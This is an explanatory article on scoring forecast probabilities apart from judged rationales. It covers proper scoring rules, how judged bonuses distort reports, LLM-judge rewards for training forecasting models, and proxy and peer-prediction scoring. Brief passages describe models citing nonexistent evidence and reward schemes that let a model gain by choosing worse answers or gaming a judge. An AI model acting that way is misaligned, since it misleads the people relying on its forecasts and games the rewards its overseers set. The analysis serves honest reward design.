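# Scoring forecast probabilities separately from graders' judgments of the written rationale

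## What is being graded, and the ways to keep the number and the argument apart

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Forecasters often attach a rationale, a written explanation of why they chose that number. An intelligence analyst might send a percentage with a memo, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, might reach its percentage after a long run of searching and reasoning. A grader can give the number and the rationale one overall mark, or score them separately so that a persuasive rationale doesn't raise the grade of a poor forecast. This choice matters most when the work has to be graded before the outcome is known.

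### Forecasts, rationales and resolution

Forecasting contests ask for numbers because words are too vague to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context. The questions must be precise too. A typical one, from the AI training system that Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *FutureWorld*, is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on April 18.

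Resolution is the moment when the outcome of a forecasting question becomes known and is recorded. Some questions have several parts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) treats "Who will win the NBA championship?" as an event with a separate yes-or-no proposition for each team, and counts the event as resolved only when every proposition has an outcome.

Rationales vary enormously in length. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a large geopolitical forecasting tournament called ACE from 2011 to 2015, in which written explanations were optional. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a median length of 35 words across 55,463 rationales from the tournament, excluding any under ten words. By contrast, one AI forecaster that Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained for *Belief-State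 Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* wrote about 47,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, most of it reasoning.

### The Brier score

After resolution, grading the number takes one line of arithmetic. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Take a forecast of 80%. If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% always gets 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score.)

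The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30 and reporting 50% gives 0.25, which are both worse because lower scores are better. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports f expects a score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is uncertainty that the choice of report can't change. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when f equals p.

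Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the example of linear scoring, where the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, the person who believes 70% expects 0.58 points for reporting 70% and 0.70 points for reporting 100%. The best strategy is always to answer 0% or 100%, so the organiser receives forecasts that don't reflect what the forecasters believe.

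### Why anyone asks for a grade before resolution

A proper scoring rule can score a forecast only after the outcome is known, which can take a long time. Questions in the ACE tournament stayed open for weeks or months. Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, released a set of test questions that resolves in 2028. A manager who has to act on one of two conflicting forecasts this week cannot use a score that arrives in two years. The manager needs an interim grade, which is one given before the question resolves.

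In reinforcement learning, an AI model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the model toward the attempts with higher rewards. If the reward depends on real events, training has to wait for them. Chai and colleagues object to outcome rewards because of this delay and because the rewards are noisy, since luck can make a careless forecast right or a careful one wrong.

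The score for a single forecast is noisy. Even if 10% is exactly the right forecast, the event will happen one time in ten, and the forecaster will get a poor score of 0.81. Chai and colleagues offer weaker, though more direct, evidence of this noise. They checked 150 AI forecasting runs for errors of process, such as overstated evidence, and found that runs with errors picked the correct outcome about as often as runs without. But those runs covered only 30 questions, so the check could easily have missed a moderate difference. Luck averages out over many questions, so it helps to distinguish forecast-level accuracy (how good one forecast was) from forecaster-level accuracy (how good one person or model is on average).

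Han and colleagues shorten the wait without grading early by training on questions that should resolve the next day. Their system collects questions at 20:00, stores the model's forecasts, and looks up the answers at 20:30 the following evening. *Future-as-Label* (2026) likewise describes training with rewards that come only from resolved outcomes. Next-day questions suit temperatures and prices, but forecasts about next year's election or the effects of a policy still require either waiting or some kind of interim grade.

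### The problem

Suppose two forecasters are asked whether the central bank will cut interest rates by June. One says 60% and writes two fluent pages on the bank's history, its recent speeches and the personalities on its committee. The other says 85% and writes two lines: inflation has been below target for four months, and the bank has usually cut in that situation. A reader who has to rank them today will probably put the two pages first, because they look like more work and leave fewer questions open. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, may give the opposite ranking. If the bank cuts, the 60% forecast scores 0.16 and the 85% forecast about 0.02. If it does not, they score 0.36 and 0.72. The 85% forecast has the better expected score whenever the true probability is above 72.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The length and polish of the rationales don't help the reader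 judge whether it is, but their content might. The two pages could include a serious reason to doubt the cut, and the two lines mention how the bank behaved in similar cases, which is often the most useful fact available. A single grade reflects both the evidence and its presentation, without showing how much each contributed. Raters in the ACE tournament tended to favor longer rationales, even though length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of an individual forecast.

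### The designs

Four arrangements recur in research and practice. Number-blind rating is a version of two-track grading, but it has its own row because hiding the number changes what a rater can notice.

| Design | Who sees what | When the grade is available | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint grading | One grader sees the probability and the rationale | At once | One grade covers both |
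| Number-only grading | The grader or scoring rule uses the probability alone | After resolution under a proper scoring rule; earlier if the grader compares the number with other forecasts | One grade, with no mark for the rationale |
| Two-track grading | A scoring rule uses the probability and the outcome; a separate assessor reads the rationale, perhaps with the probability in view | Often at once for the rationale; after resolution for the probability | Two results, side by side |
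| Two-track grading with number-blind rating | As above, but the assessor cannot see the probability | As above | Two results, side by side |

The reward that Chai and colleagues use to train a forecasting model is a current example of joint grading. An LLM judge (a language model that grades text) reads a stretch of the forecasting model's searches and reasoning along with its stated probabilities, without being given the outcome. It grades them under five headings: search, evidence, inference, probability and history (how faithfully the model's running notes preserve what it found). Each heading has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The reward is the average across headings, scaled to between 0 and 1, but a serious fault such as a fabricated fact makes it −1.

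Because the rubric averages its marks, a stretch of work that gets full marks everywhere except probability, where it gets nothing, still earns 0.8. Even the marks for probability depend on whether the number has a defensible basis in the text, since the judge has no outcome to compare it with. A rubric like this may catch plenty of bad reasoning, but only resolved questions can show whether it also catches bad probabilities.

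**Number-only grading.** IARPA scored only the probabilities in its tournament. Tetlock and colleagues report that the official measure was the cumulative Brier score across more than 200 questions, and that the competing research teams could produce their probabilities however they liked. Forecasters can still write rationales under number-only grading. Yang and colleagues ask every model in their benchmark, Prophet Arena, for a short rationale and keep it for later analysis, but they compute the quantitative scores from the probabilities alone.

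A grader can also assess the number alone before the question resolves. Paleka and Sudhir test whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. A model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election has made a mistake that a grader can detect before the election.

In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) report separate results for the forecast, the evidence and the reasoning, without combining them into one number. For evidence, they measure what share of the forecaster's cited sources also appears in a reference collection. For reasoning, they measure how many of the most important events in a causal reconstruction of the story the forecaster identified. They build both references with hindsight, so they can grade evidence and reasoning this way only after a question resolves. To avoid waiting, they use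 questions that have already resolved and hide everything published after a simulated forecast date.

Yang and colleagues also add a reasoning assessment to Prophet Arena, in which an LLM judge rates five aspects of each forecast, including whether the reasoning matches the prediction. A judge can hardly assess that without seeing the prediction, so the predicted probability may influence the reasoning rating, even though that rating does not affect the probability's score.

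An organiser who needs a single ranking can add the two scores using weights, but this can undo the benefit of keeping them separate. If the rationale's mark depends on the reported probability, an honest report may no longer earn the best expected total, a result that the theory of scoring rules makes precise.

**Number-blind rating.** In the last season of the ACE tournament, organisers showed selected rationales to forecasters on a parallel platform and hid the attached probabilities. According to Karvetski and colleagues, these raters had already forecast the same questions themselves, and they scored each rationale's usefulness from one to five.

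Hiding the number keeps raters from rewarding a rationale merely because they agree with its probability. This works imperfectly, since a rationale that calls an event "nearly certain" reveals roughly what the number is. A fluent but empty rationale can also still earn a high rating, though it cannot improve the forecaster's Brier score. Hiding the number also keeps raters from noticing when an argument for 30% accompanies a forecast of 85%. That check seems worth having. When Karvetski and colleagues used an LLM to score rationales on dozens of reasoning patterns, with the forecasts in view, agreement between forecast and rationale had the largest positive weight in their model for predicting accuracy.

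### What separation has to gain, and what it can lose

The main reason to score forecasts separately from their rationales is persuasion bias, the part of a grade that comes from how convincing a rationale sounds rather than how accurate the forecast is. The argument against separation is that a grader who ignores the text loses information about the forecaster's reasoning. Both the bias and the lost information can be measured, at least in principle, but they require different evidence.

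The cleanest test for persuasion bias is an experiment in which researchers give graders the same question and probability, but randomly vary whether they see a rationale or which one they see. Any difference in average grades comes from the text, but it doesn't by itself show bias, because a good rationale should influence a sensible grader. The researchers also have to wait until the question resolves and check whether grades given with the text tracked accuracy better than grades given without it. If the text changed the grades a lot but made them only slightly more accurate, most of the change was persuasion.

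Tournament records are a weaker substitute where no one has run such an experiment. Karvetski and colleagues fitted two statistical models using the same features, including reasoning patterns and length, one to predict human ratings and the other to predict accuracy. A feature with a large weight for ratings and almost none for accuracy may reflect persuasion bias, but raters may instead have been responding to something unmeasured that tends to accompany the feature.

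The information lost is harder to estimate, but one starting point is how well the text predicts accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues measured this for single forecasts and for forecasters. They compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts from other people on the same question, which roughly adjusts for difficulty. For each forecaster, they averaged standardised scores over a season. A composite of LLM-scored reasoning patterns correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters. Much of the difference comes from luck in individual outcomes, which averaging reduces.

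Those correlations probably overstate how much a grader misses by seeing only the number. The composite was fitted to past outcomes, an advantage ordinary readers lack, and the LLM could see the probabilities. Some of the LLM's success may therefore reflect information already in the number, such as whether a forecast is too extreme. A stricter test would first predict accuracy from the probability, the crowd's view and the forecaster's record, then measure how much the rationale improves that prediction. The improvement will vary with the setting, and it will be larger for a newcomer than for someone with 200 resolved forecasts.

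Reading a rationale can also reveal faults that a good Brier score does not. Chi and colleagues point out that a model can get the right answer by remembering it from training or while citing evidence that does not exist. To measure this part of the loss, researchers would need to plant or identify such faults and count how many a grader catches with and without the text.

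## What theory says about mixing a rule-based score with a judged one

Adding a judge's mark to a Brier score can give forecasters a reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. The strength of this incentive depends mostly on whether changing the reported probability changes the judge's mark.

### How a judged bonus moves the number

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q.

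Now suppose a judge gives a mark r(p) that depends on the reported number, and the organiser adds it with weight λ. Low Brier scores are good, so the Brier score enters with a minus sign. The forecaster wants to maximise

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q) + λr(p)

At the best report the slope of this expression is zero, so −2(p − q) + λr′(p) = 0, which gives

p = q + (λ/2)r′(p)

Here r′(p) is how fast the judge's mark rises with the reported probability p. Unless r′(q) is zero, the forecaster does better by reporting a probability other than q.

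A judge who likes confident forecasts might award r(p) = |2p − 1|, which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. Above 50% the slope is 2. If the judge's score has a weight of λ = 0.10, a forecaster who believes 0.70 should report 0.70 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.80. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22, but the weighted bonus grows from 0.04 to 0.06, so the forecaster gains 0.01 overall. Other forecasters also do best by moving their reports 10 percentage points away from 50%, or as far as the scale allows. Everyone who believes 90% or more therefore reports 100%, and nobody reports anything between 40% and 60%.

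If the judge instead marks forecasts down by their squared distance from the judge's own view c, the best report is (q + λc)/(1 + λ), a weighted average of the forecaster's belief q and c. A small λ shifts the report only slightly. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.70 and faces a judge who thinks 0.50 reports about 0.68 when λ is 0.10. Joint grading before resolution has no Brier term, so the grade gives the forecaster no reason to report their belief, and the best report is whatever number the judge likes most.

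*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that an organiser who knows the bonus can work back from the report to the belief, provided the best report is not stuck at 0% or 100%. In the example, the organiser would subtract 10 percentage points from a report of 80%. But a report of 100% could come from any belief above 90%. Few organisers know the slope of a human judge's preferences, and it may differ between judges.

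The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the Brier score penalises a small error equally everywhere, while the logarithmic score penalises errors much more heavily near 0% and 100%. Adding the same confidence bonus to the logarithmic score gives p = q + λp(1 − p)r′(p). A belief of 0.70 becomes a report of about 0.74, and 0.95 becomes about 0.96, where the Brier version would push it to 1. (The two scores use different units, so a weight of 0.10 is not equally generous in both.)

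### When the grade triggers a decision

The judged part of the reward is often a decision, such as whether a manager acts on the forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will move a ceremony to a banquet hall if it is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. A proper scoring rule alone won't keep this forecaster honest, because a small exaggeration near the mayor's threshold barely lowers the forecaster's expected score and gets the hall the booking.

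Boutilier proposes giving the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If a booking is worth 0.04 Brier points to the forecaster, the mayor deducts 0.04 whenever the ceremony goes indoors, which removes the motive to exaggerate. The mayor has to know the size of the gain to do this, but Boutilier shows that partial knowledge still limits the damage. With the Brier score, a misreport of size d worsens the expected score by d², so if the mayor's deduction is too small by 0.01, the forecaster will shift the report by at most 0.10.

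Lovén and Tarkoma keep the payment the same but move the approval threshold. Suppose a manager wants to approve projects with at least a 60% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the forecaster. Exaggerating by 0.20 lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.20² = 0.04, so someone who believes exactly 60% breaks even by reporting 80%, and someone who believes less would lose by doing so. If the manager approves reports of 80% and above, the right projects are approved. But the reports are still distorted, because everyone who believes between 60% and 80% reports exactly 80%. That is fine for a manager who only needs a yes or no, but useless for one who wants to combine the forecast with others or check its calibration later.

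### Keeping the bonus away from the number

The simplest way to keep the bonus from distorting the reported probability is to make the bonus independent of that probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when a term that does not involve the forecast is added. If the judge's mark depends only on the text, its slope with respect to p is zero and the formula above reduces to p = q. This holds however large λ is and however easily the judge is fooled. A forecaster may write nonsense in the rationale to please the judge and still do best by reporting an honest probability.

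*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle to train a language model on questions with known answers. The model gives an answer and a confidence level. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. Since correctness doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly, whichever answer it gives. On a question-answering dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

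Their analysis also shows that a reward can encourage honest confidence and still favour worse answers. With the Brier score, an answer with probability a of being right, given with honest confidence, earns an expected reward of a − a(1 − a) = a², so answers that are more likely to be right earn more. This is no longer true if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. An answer with an even chance of being right then earns about −0.19, while an answer that the model knows is wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The model therefore has a reason to choose the worse answer, though its confidence is honest in both cases. A bonus that doesn't depend on the stated probability preserves the incentive to report that probability honestly, but the organiser still has to check how the total reward affects the forecaster's other choices.

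Forecasters also have to care about their expected total, and prizes can make them care about rank instead. MacKay describes a World Cup forecasting contest in the mathematics department at York, where a winner-takes-all prize gave players in second or third place a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts near the end. MacKay, who was leading the first contest, switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, find the same incentive on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform where some tournaments paid only the top few places. An organiser who adds Brier scores to text marks and gives a prize for the highest total creates the same problem, even if the text marks don't depend on the forecast probability.

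Risk aversion can also distort forecasts. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the quadratic rule, the family that includes the Brier score, as an example of a rule that is not proper for forecasters who dislike risk. A report of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a cautious forecaster may move their report toward 50%, accepting a slightly worse average score for less variation.

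A rationale whose wording implies a probability doesn't give the forecaster a reason to report a false one, as long as the judge marks only the text. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% can write "nearly certain" in the rationale and still report 70%.

Penalising mismatches between the text and the number can distort the forecast if the judge also prefers confident prose. Without that preference the penalty is harmless, since an honest forecaster can write a text that fits an honest number. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.70 but has written a text that implies 0.90 because such texts get better marks, and the penalty for a mismatch is 0.25 times the squared gap. The best report is then (0.70 + 0.25 × 0.90)/1.25 = 0.74, so the judge's preference has raised the reported probability through the mismatch penalty. An organiser can avoid this by recording mismatches as a separate result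 and leaving them out of the reward.

### What happens to effort

Even when honest reporting is optimal, the forecaster still decides how much work to put into the belief they report. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this choice of effort for employees with several duties. Its leading example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers have limited time, so rewarding the skills the test measures may draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

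A forecaster divides time between research and writing. Suppose their forecast is typically 10 points away from the true probability, and another hour of research would cut this to 9. That hour would improve the expected Brier score by 0.0100 − 0.0081 = 0.0019. If an hour of polishing would instead raise the text mark from 0.60 to 0.65, then at a weight of 0.10 it would add 0.005 to the combined score. The forecaster therefore polishes the text, and honestly reports a belief that is less accurate than it could have been. The gain from polishing is also less risky, because the Brier score depends on luck.

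Rewarding only the probability pushes effort away from the written rationale. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prizes, because sharing their reasoning helped competitors. The organisers of one tournament eventually required at least three comments from each participant. An organiser who wants to learn from rationales may have to pay for them.

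In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding one task weakens when a competing task is hard to measure, and in an extreme case fixed pay is best. Their example is a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail are essential but impossible to measure. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's effort away from both, so the homeowner does best to offer no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. By the same logic, an organiser who badly needs sound reasoning but cannot grade it well should be wary of large rewards for accuracy as well as for the written rationale.

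They also recommend splitting jobs so that one person does the easily measured work and another does the rest. A team could have one person produce the probabilities and another write the briefing, though the briefing would then reveal less about how the forecaster reached them.

All of this assumes that the tasks compete. In the same model, if doing one task makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the first gets stronger. Writing a rationale might improve the forecast by exposing a gap in the argument, but we can't determine from theory whether this benefit is larger than the effect of competition between the tasks.

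### The noise in an unbiased score

Relying only on Brier scores would avoid these problems with judged marks, but Brier scores are very noisy. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.70, and one forecaster says 0.70 while another says 0.80. If the event happens, as it will 70% of the time, their scores are 0.09 and 0.04, so the overconfident forecaster scores better by 0.05. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.49 and 0.64, so the overconfident forecaster scores worse by 0.15.

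On average the accurate forecaster is ahead by 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01. The two possible differences are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation of the difference on one question is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Averaging over n independent questions divides this by √n. The expected lead of 0.01 equals two standard errors when √n is about 18.3, or about 336 questions. Even then, the worse forecaster has roughly a 2% chance of being ahead.

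Separating a perfect forecaster from one who is wrong by d takes 16t(1 − t)/d² questions, where t is the true probability. MacKay's figure of 400 questions for a 10-point error at a true probability of 50% fits this formula. Halving the error quadruples the number of questions. At a true probability of 70%, a 5-point error requires 1,344 questions, which is close to the estimate in FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes at least 1,000 hard questions.

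Simulations with more varied questions give similar results. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) models tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. A forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points only 78% of the time. Winning is an even weaker sign of accuracy in a large field. When Aldous simulated 300 contestants with typical errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. Their forecasts and scores were all nearly the same, while some of the many less accurate contestants made errors that happened to improve their scores. The paradox faded when Aldous removed the near-perfect forecasters from the simulation. Real contestants also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, which the model doesn't include.

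These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but real questions often aren't, since a single election can decide twenty of them at once. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation study from Metaculus, found that 100 independent questions revealed a statistically significant difference less than half the time, even when the gap in skill was fairly large, and warned that correlation would raise the number required. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.01, then 336 questions carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, and no number of questions can carry more than 100 independent ones would.

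### How much weight a rating deserves

A rating of the rationale is available early, but it includes persuasion bias. Whether it is worth using depends on how its total error compares with that of the alternatives. Only persuasion bias that differs between forecasters, such as higher ratings for those who write well, can change their ranking, because bias that raises every rating equally leaves the order the same.

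Suppose an organiser wants to estimate a forecaster's long-run accuracy and has a record of resolved questions, a rating of the person's rationales, and the average accuracy of forecasters in general. If the errors in these three estimates are independent, the best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its mean squared error. The mean squared error of the record is 0.092²/n, where n is the number of resolved questions, so it shrinks towards zero as more questions resolve. The mean squared error of the rating is b² + v/m, where b is the typical size of the bias, v is the random variation in a single rating and m is the number of rationales rated. Rating more rationales reduces v/m but not b².

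The table below uses invented but plausible values. A forecaster's true average Brier score typically differs from the overall mean by 0.01, and the rating, converted to Brier units, has a typical error of 0.02.

| Resolved questions | Weight on the record | Weight on the rating | Weight on the average forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 100 | 49% | 10% | 41% |
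| 336 | 76% | 5% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 8% |

Even this poor rating, with an error twice as large as the typical difference between forecasters, deserves more weight than the record after ten questions. By 100 questions, the record deserves nearly five times as much weight as the rating. A rating with an error of 0.01 would start with 50% of the weight and still have 31% after 100 questions, while one with an error of 0.05 would start with 4% and hardly be worth collecting. Tournament records contain both ratings and outcomes, so they can show which error is realistic. Karvetski and colleagues computed forecaster-level accuracy only for people who had made a minimum number of forecasts in a season, which excludes the noisiest records from the comparison.

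These weights are meant for estimating who is accurate, and using them to hand out rewards changes how forecasters write their rationales. If an organiser measures the rating's error on rationales written with nothing at stake and then pays for high ratings, forecasters will learn what raters like, the bias will grow, and the original weight on the rating will be too high. The organiser can correct the weight only when a new batch of questions resolves, by comparing the new outcomes with the ratings.

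## Scoring the number before the outcome is known

To grade a probability before the question resolves and without reading the rationale, an organiser has to compare it with a substitute for the outcome, either other people's forecasts or the forecaster's own answers to related questions.

### Distance from a crowd or a market

The simplest proxy, or substitute, for the outcome is the median forecast of a crowd. A prediction market price also works. People in these markets trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70%. The organiser squares the difference between the forecast and the proxy, so a forecast of 80% against a median of 70% scores 0.01.

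Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when such a score keeps forecasters honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p, without yet seeing the proxy X. Their expected score is

(p − E[X])² + Var(X)

The report doesn't affect the proxy's variance, so the best report is E[X], the forecaster's expected value for the proxy. If E[X] equals q, the proxy is unbiased and the forecaster does best by honestly reporting q. An unbiased proxy can be wrong on every question, as long as its errors average to zero. The outcome is an unbiased proxy because it is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the ordinary Brier score is a special case.

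Scoring forecasts against an unbiased proxy could work better than scoring them against the outcome, because the proxy is less noisy. When the true probability is 0.70, it takes about 336 outcomes to distinguish a forecaster who says 0.70 from one who says 0.80. If a proxy typically misses the true probability by 0.10 in random directions, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores falls from 0.092 to 0.02 per question, so 16 questions are enough.

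But real crowds and markets are usually biased. The two forecasters put the chance that the central bank would cut interest rates at 60% and 85%. Suppose the true probability is 80% and the crowd's median is 65%.

| Forecast | Squared distance from the median | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0025 | 0.2000 |
| 85% | 0.0400 | 0.1625 |

The interim grade puts the 60% forecast well ahead, although it is the worse of the two. The worse forecast wins whenever the median and the true probability lie on opposite sides of 72.5%, the midpoint between the forecasts. If the crowd makes the same kind of mistake on every question, adding questions makes the organiser more confident in the wrong ranking. The bias also affects what people report. A forecaster who believes 80% but expects a median of 65% gets the best expected score by reporting 65%.

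Forecasters who can see the median can copy it and get a perfect score. Copying can help even when a platform scores forecasts against outcomes. Sempere and Lawsen prove that if a platform adds up each forecaster's Brier scores relative to the crowd's, entering the crowd average never does worse than skipping a question. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, estimated that a new user could reach its top 100 within a few months just by copying the median. Copying also makes the crowd forecast slower to react to news, because the platform averages each new forecast with many stale ones. An organiser who grades against the median therefore has to hide it until the forecasts are in, which is hardly possible with a public market price.

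### Correcting the crowd's average

A crowd can be biased even if everyone in it is honest and competent. Witkowski and colleagues imagine a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private and then forecast the chance of heads on the next flip. Someone who saw heads should say 68%. If both saw heads, their combined evidence supports about 76%, but the average of their forecasts is still 68%.

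The coin example also shows the problem with scoring one forecaster by distance from another. The person who saw heads thinks there is a 68% chance that the other person also saw heads and will say 68%, and a 32% chance that the other person saw tails and will say 32%. The other person's expected report is therefore 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.56. The person who saw heads does best by reporting 56% despite believing 68%, so the score gives people a reason to discount evidence that only they have.

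Witkowski and colleagues correct for this by pushing the crowd's mean forecast m away from 50%:

proxy = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

A mean of 70% becomes a proxy of 84%. How far to move the mean depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both people had watched the same coin flip, the mean would need no correction.

They tested this proxy on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, one of the research teams in the ACE tournament, using forecasts from each question's first week. For each of 210 pairs of forecasters who shared at least 60 questions, they used up to 30 questions to pick the better forecaster and then checked the choice against Brier scores on 30 others. Since Brier scores on 30 questions can also favor the wrong person, they adjusted for errors in the check. They estimated that the proxy picked the better forecaster 73% of the time with 30 questions, compared with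 82% for real outcomes and 50% for guessing. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes, presumably because it is less noisy. After that it improved more slowly and seemed to level off, as it would if it had a small bias.

This is a good result for a score available within a week, but the forecasters in the data had no reason to game the proxy. Witkowski and colleagues accept that any such proxy will be slightly biased, and argue that forecasters could exploit the bias only if they knew it. That seems right when the errors have no consistent direction, but it is less reassuring on a topic where a specialist knows which way the crowd is usually wrong.

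### Treating a peer's forecast as an unreliable outcome

Peer prediction is a family of methods that score people's reports against each other, with rules designed to make honesty pay. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, use other forecasters to supply a substitute outcome and then correct for its errors. The organiser picks another forecaster at random and turns that person's probability into a "yes" or "no" by a random draw, so that a forecast of 70% becomes "yes" 70% of the time. The organiser then estimates how often such answers are wrong. If they are wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the event happens, the corrected score is

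(0.8 × Brier score if the answer is right − 0.2 × Brier score if it is wrong) / 0.6

For a forecast of 80%, the Brier score is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The corrected score is (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64)/0.6 = −0.16 for a substitute "yes" and 0.84 for a substitute "no". If the event will happen, the substitute is "yes" 80% of the time, and the average corrected score is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04. If it won't happen, the average is 0.64. Both averages equal the true Brier score, although the organiser hasn't seen an outcome. The correction adds noise, since the gap between the two possible scores grows from 0.60 to 1.00.

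The organiser can estimate the error rates from how often three forecasters agree across many similar questions. The organiser can't tell from agreement alone whether the crowd is usually right or reports everything backwards, so they must also know whether more or fewer than half of the events will happen.

The method assumes that forecasters' errors are independent once the outcome is fixed. If they have all read the same misleading article, the organiser will mistake their agreement for accuracy. Liu and colleagues exclude this case because no mechanism can guarantee honest forecasts before outcomes are known if forecasters share side information of this kind.

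They tested the method on 14 sets of human judgments. Seven came from geopolitical forecasting projects and seven from MIT, where students and lab colleagues answered questions about trivia and art prices, among other topics. Forecasters' corrected scores correlated above 0.8 with their true Brier scores in nine of the 14 sets. On average, 40% of the people in the top tenth by corrected score were also in the top tenth by Brier score, against 10% expected by chance. When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, the correlations weakened, and the simpler proxy of Witkowski and colleagues exceeded 0.8 in more sets than the corrected scores did.

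The geopolitical data were a fairly easy test of shared error, because the majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions. The main analysis also used each person's last forecast before a question closed, when the answer was often becoming clear. Using first forecasts instead weakened the results only slightly.

The exact scoring formula may matter less than the crowd whose forecasts it uses. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used five peer-prediction scores to select the best forecasters in 14 datasets, then combined only their forecasts. All five scores led to more accurate combined forecasts than four standard methods that also work without outcomes, and the differences between the five were not statistically significant.

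### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers can also limit the crowd to forecasters with strong track records. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing these forecasters into two teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser can compute the scores as soon as both teams have answered, so the method works for questions that resolve in a century or never, such as how many lives a rejected policy would have saved.

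Both teams might settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick web search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, meaning that if two of them give it, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. Suppose that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one person does. If everyone also expects serious modelling to lead to the same number, and the prize is worth the effort, the only equilibrium is for all three to do the modelling and say 500 million.

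The hardest assumption to accept is that careful people will reach the same number. Experts still disagree, after years of studying the evidence, on many of the questions organisers would want to use this method for.

Karger and colleagues also discuss the objection that forecasters will hide their real views when they expect the other team to be biased. They reply that betting on bias is a poor strategy when the other team's members have proven accuracy.

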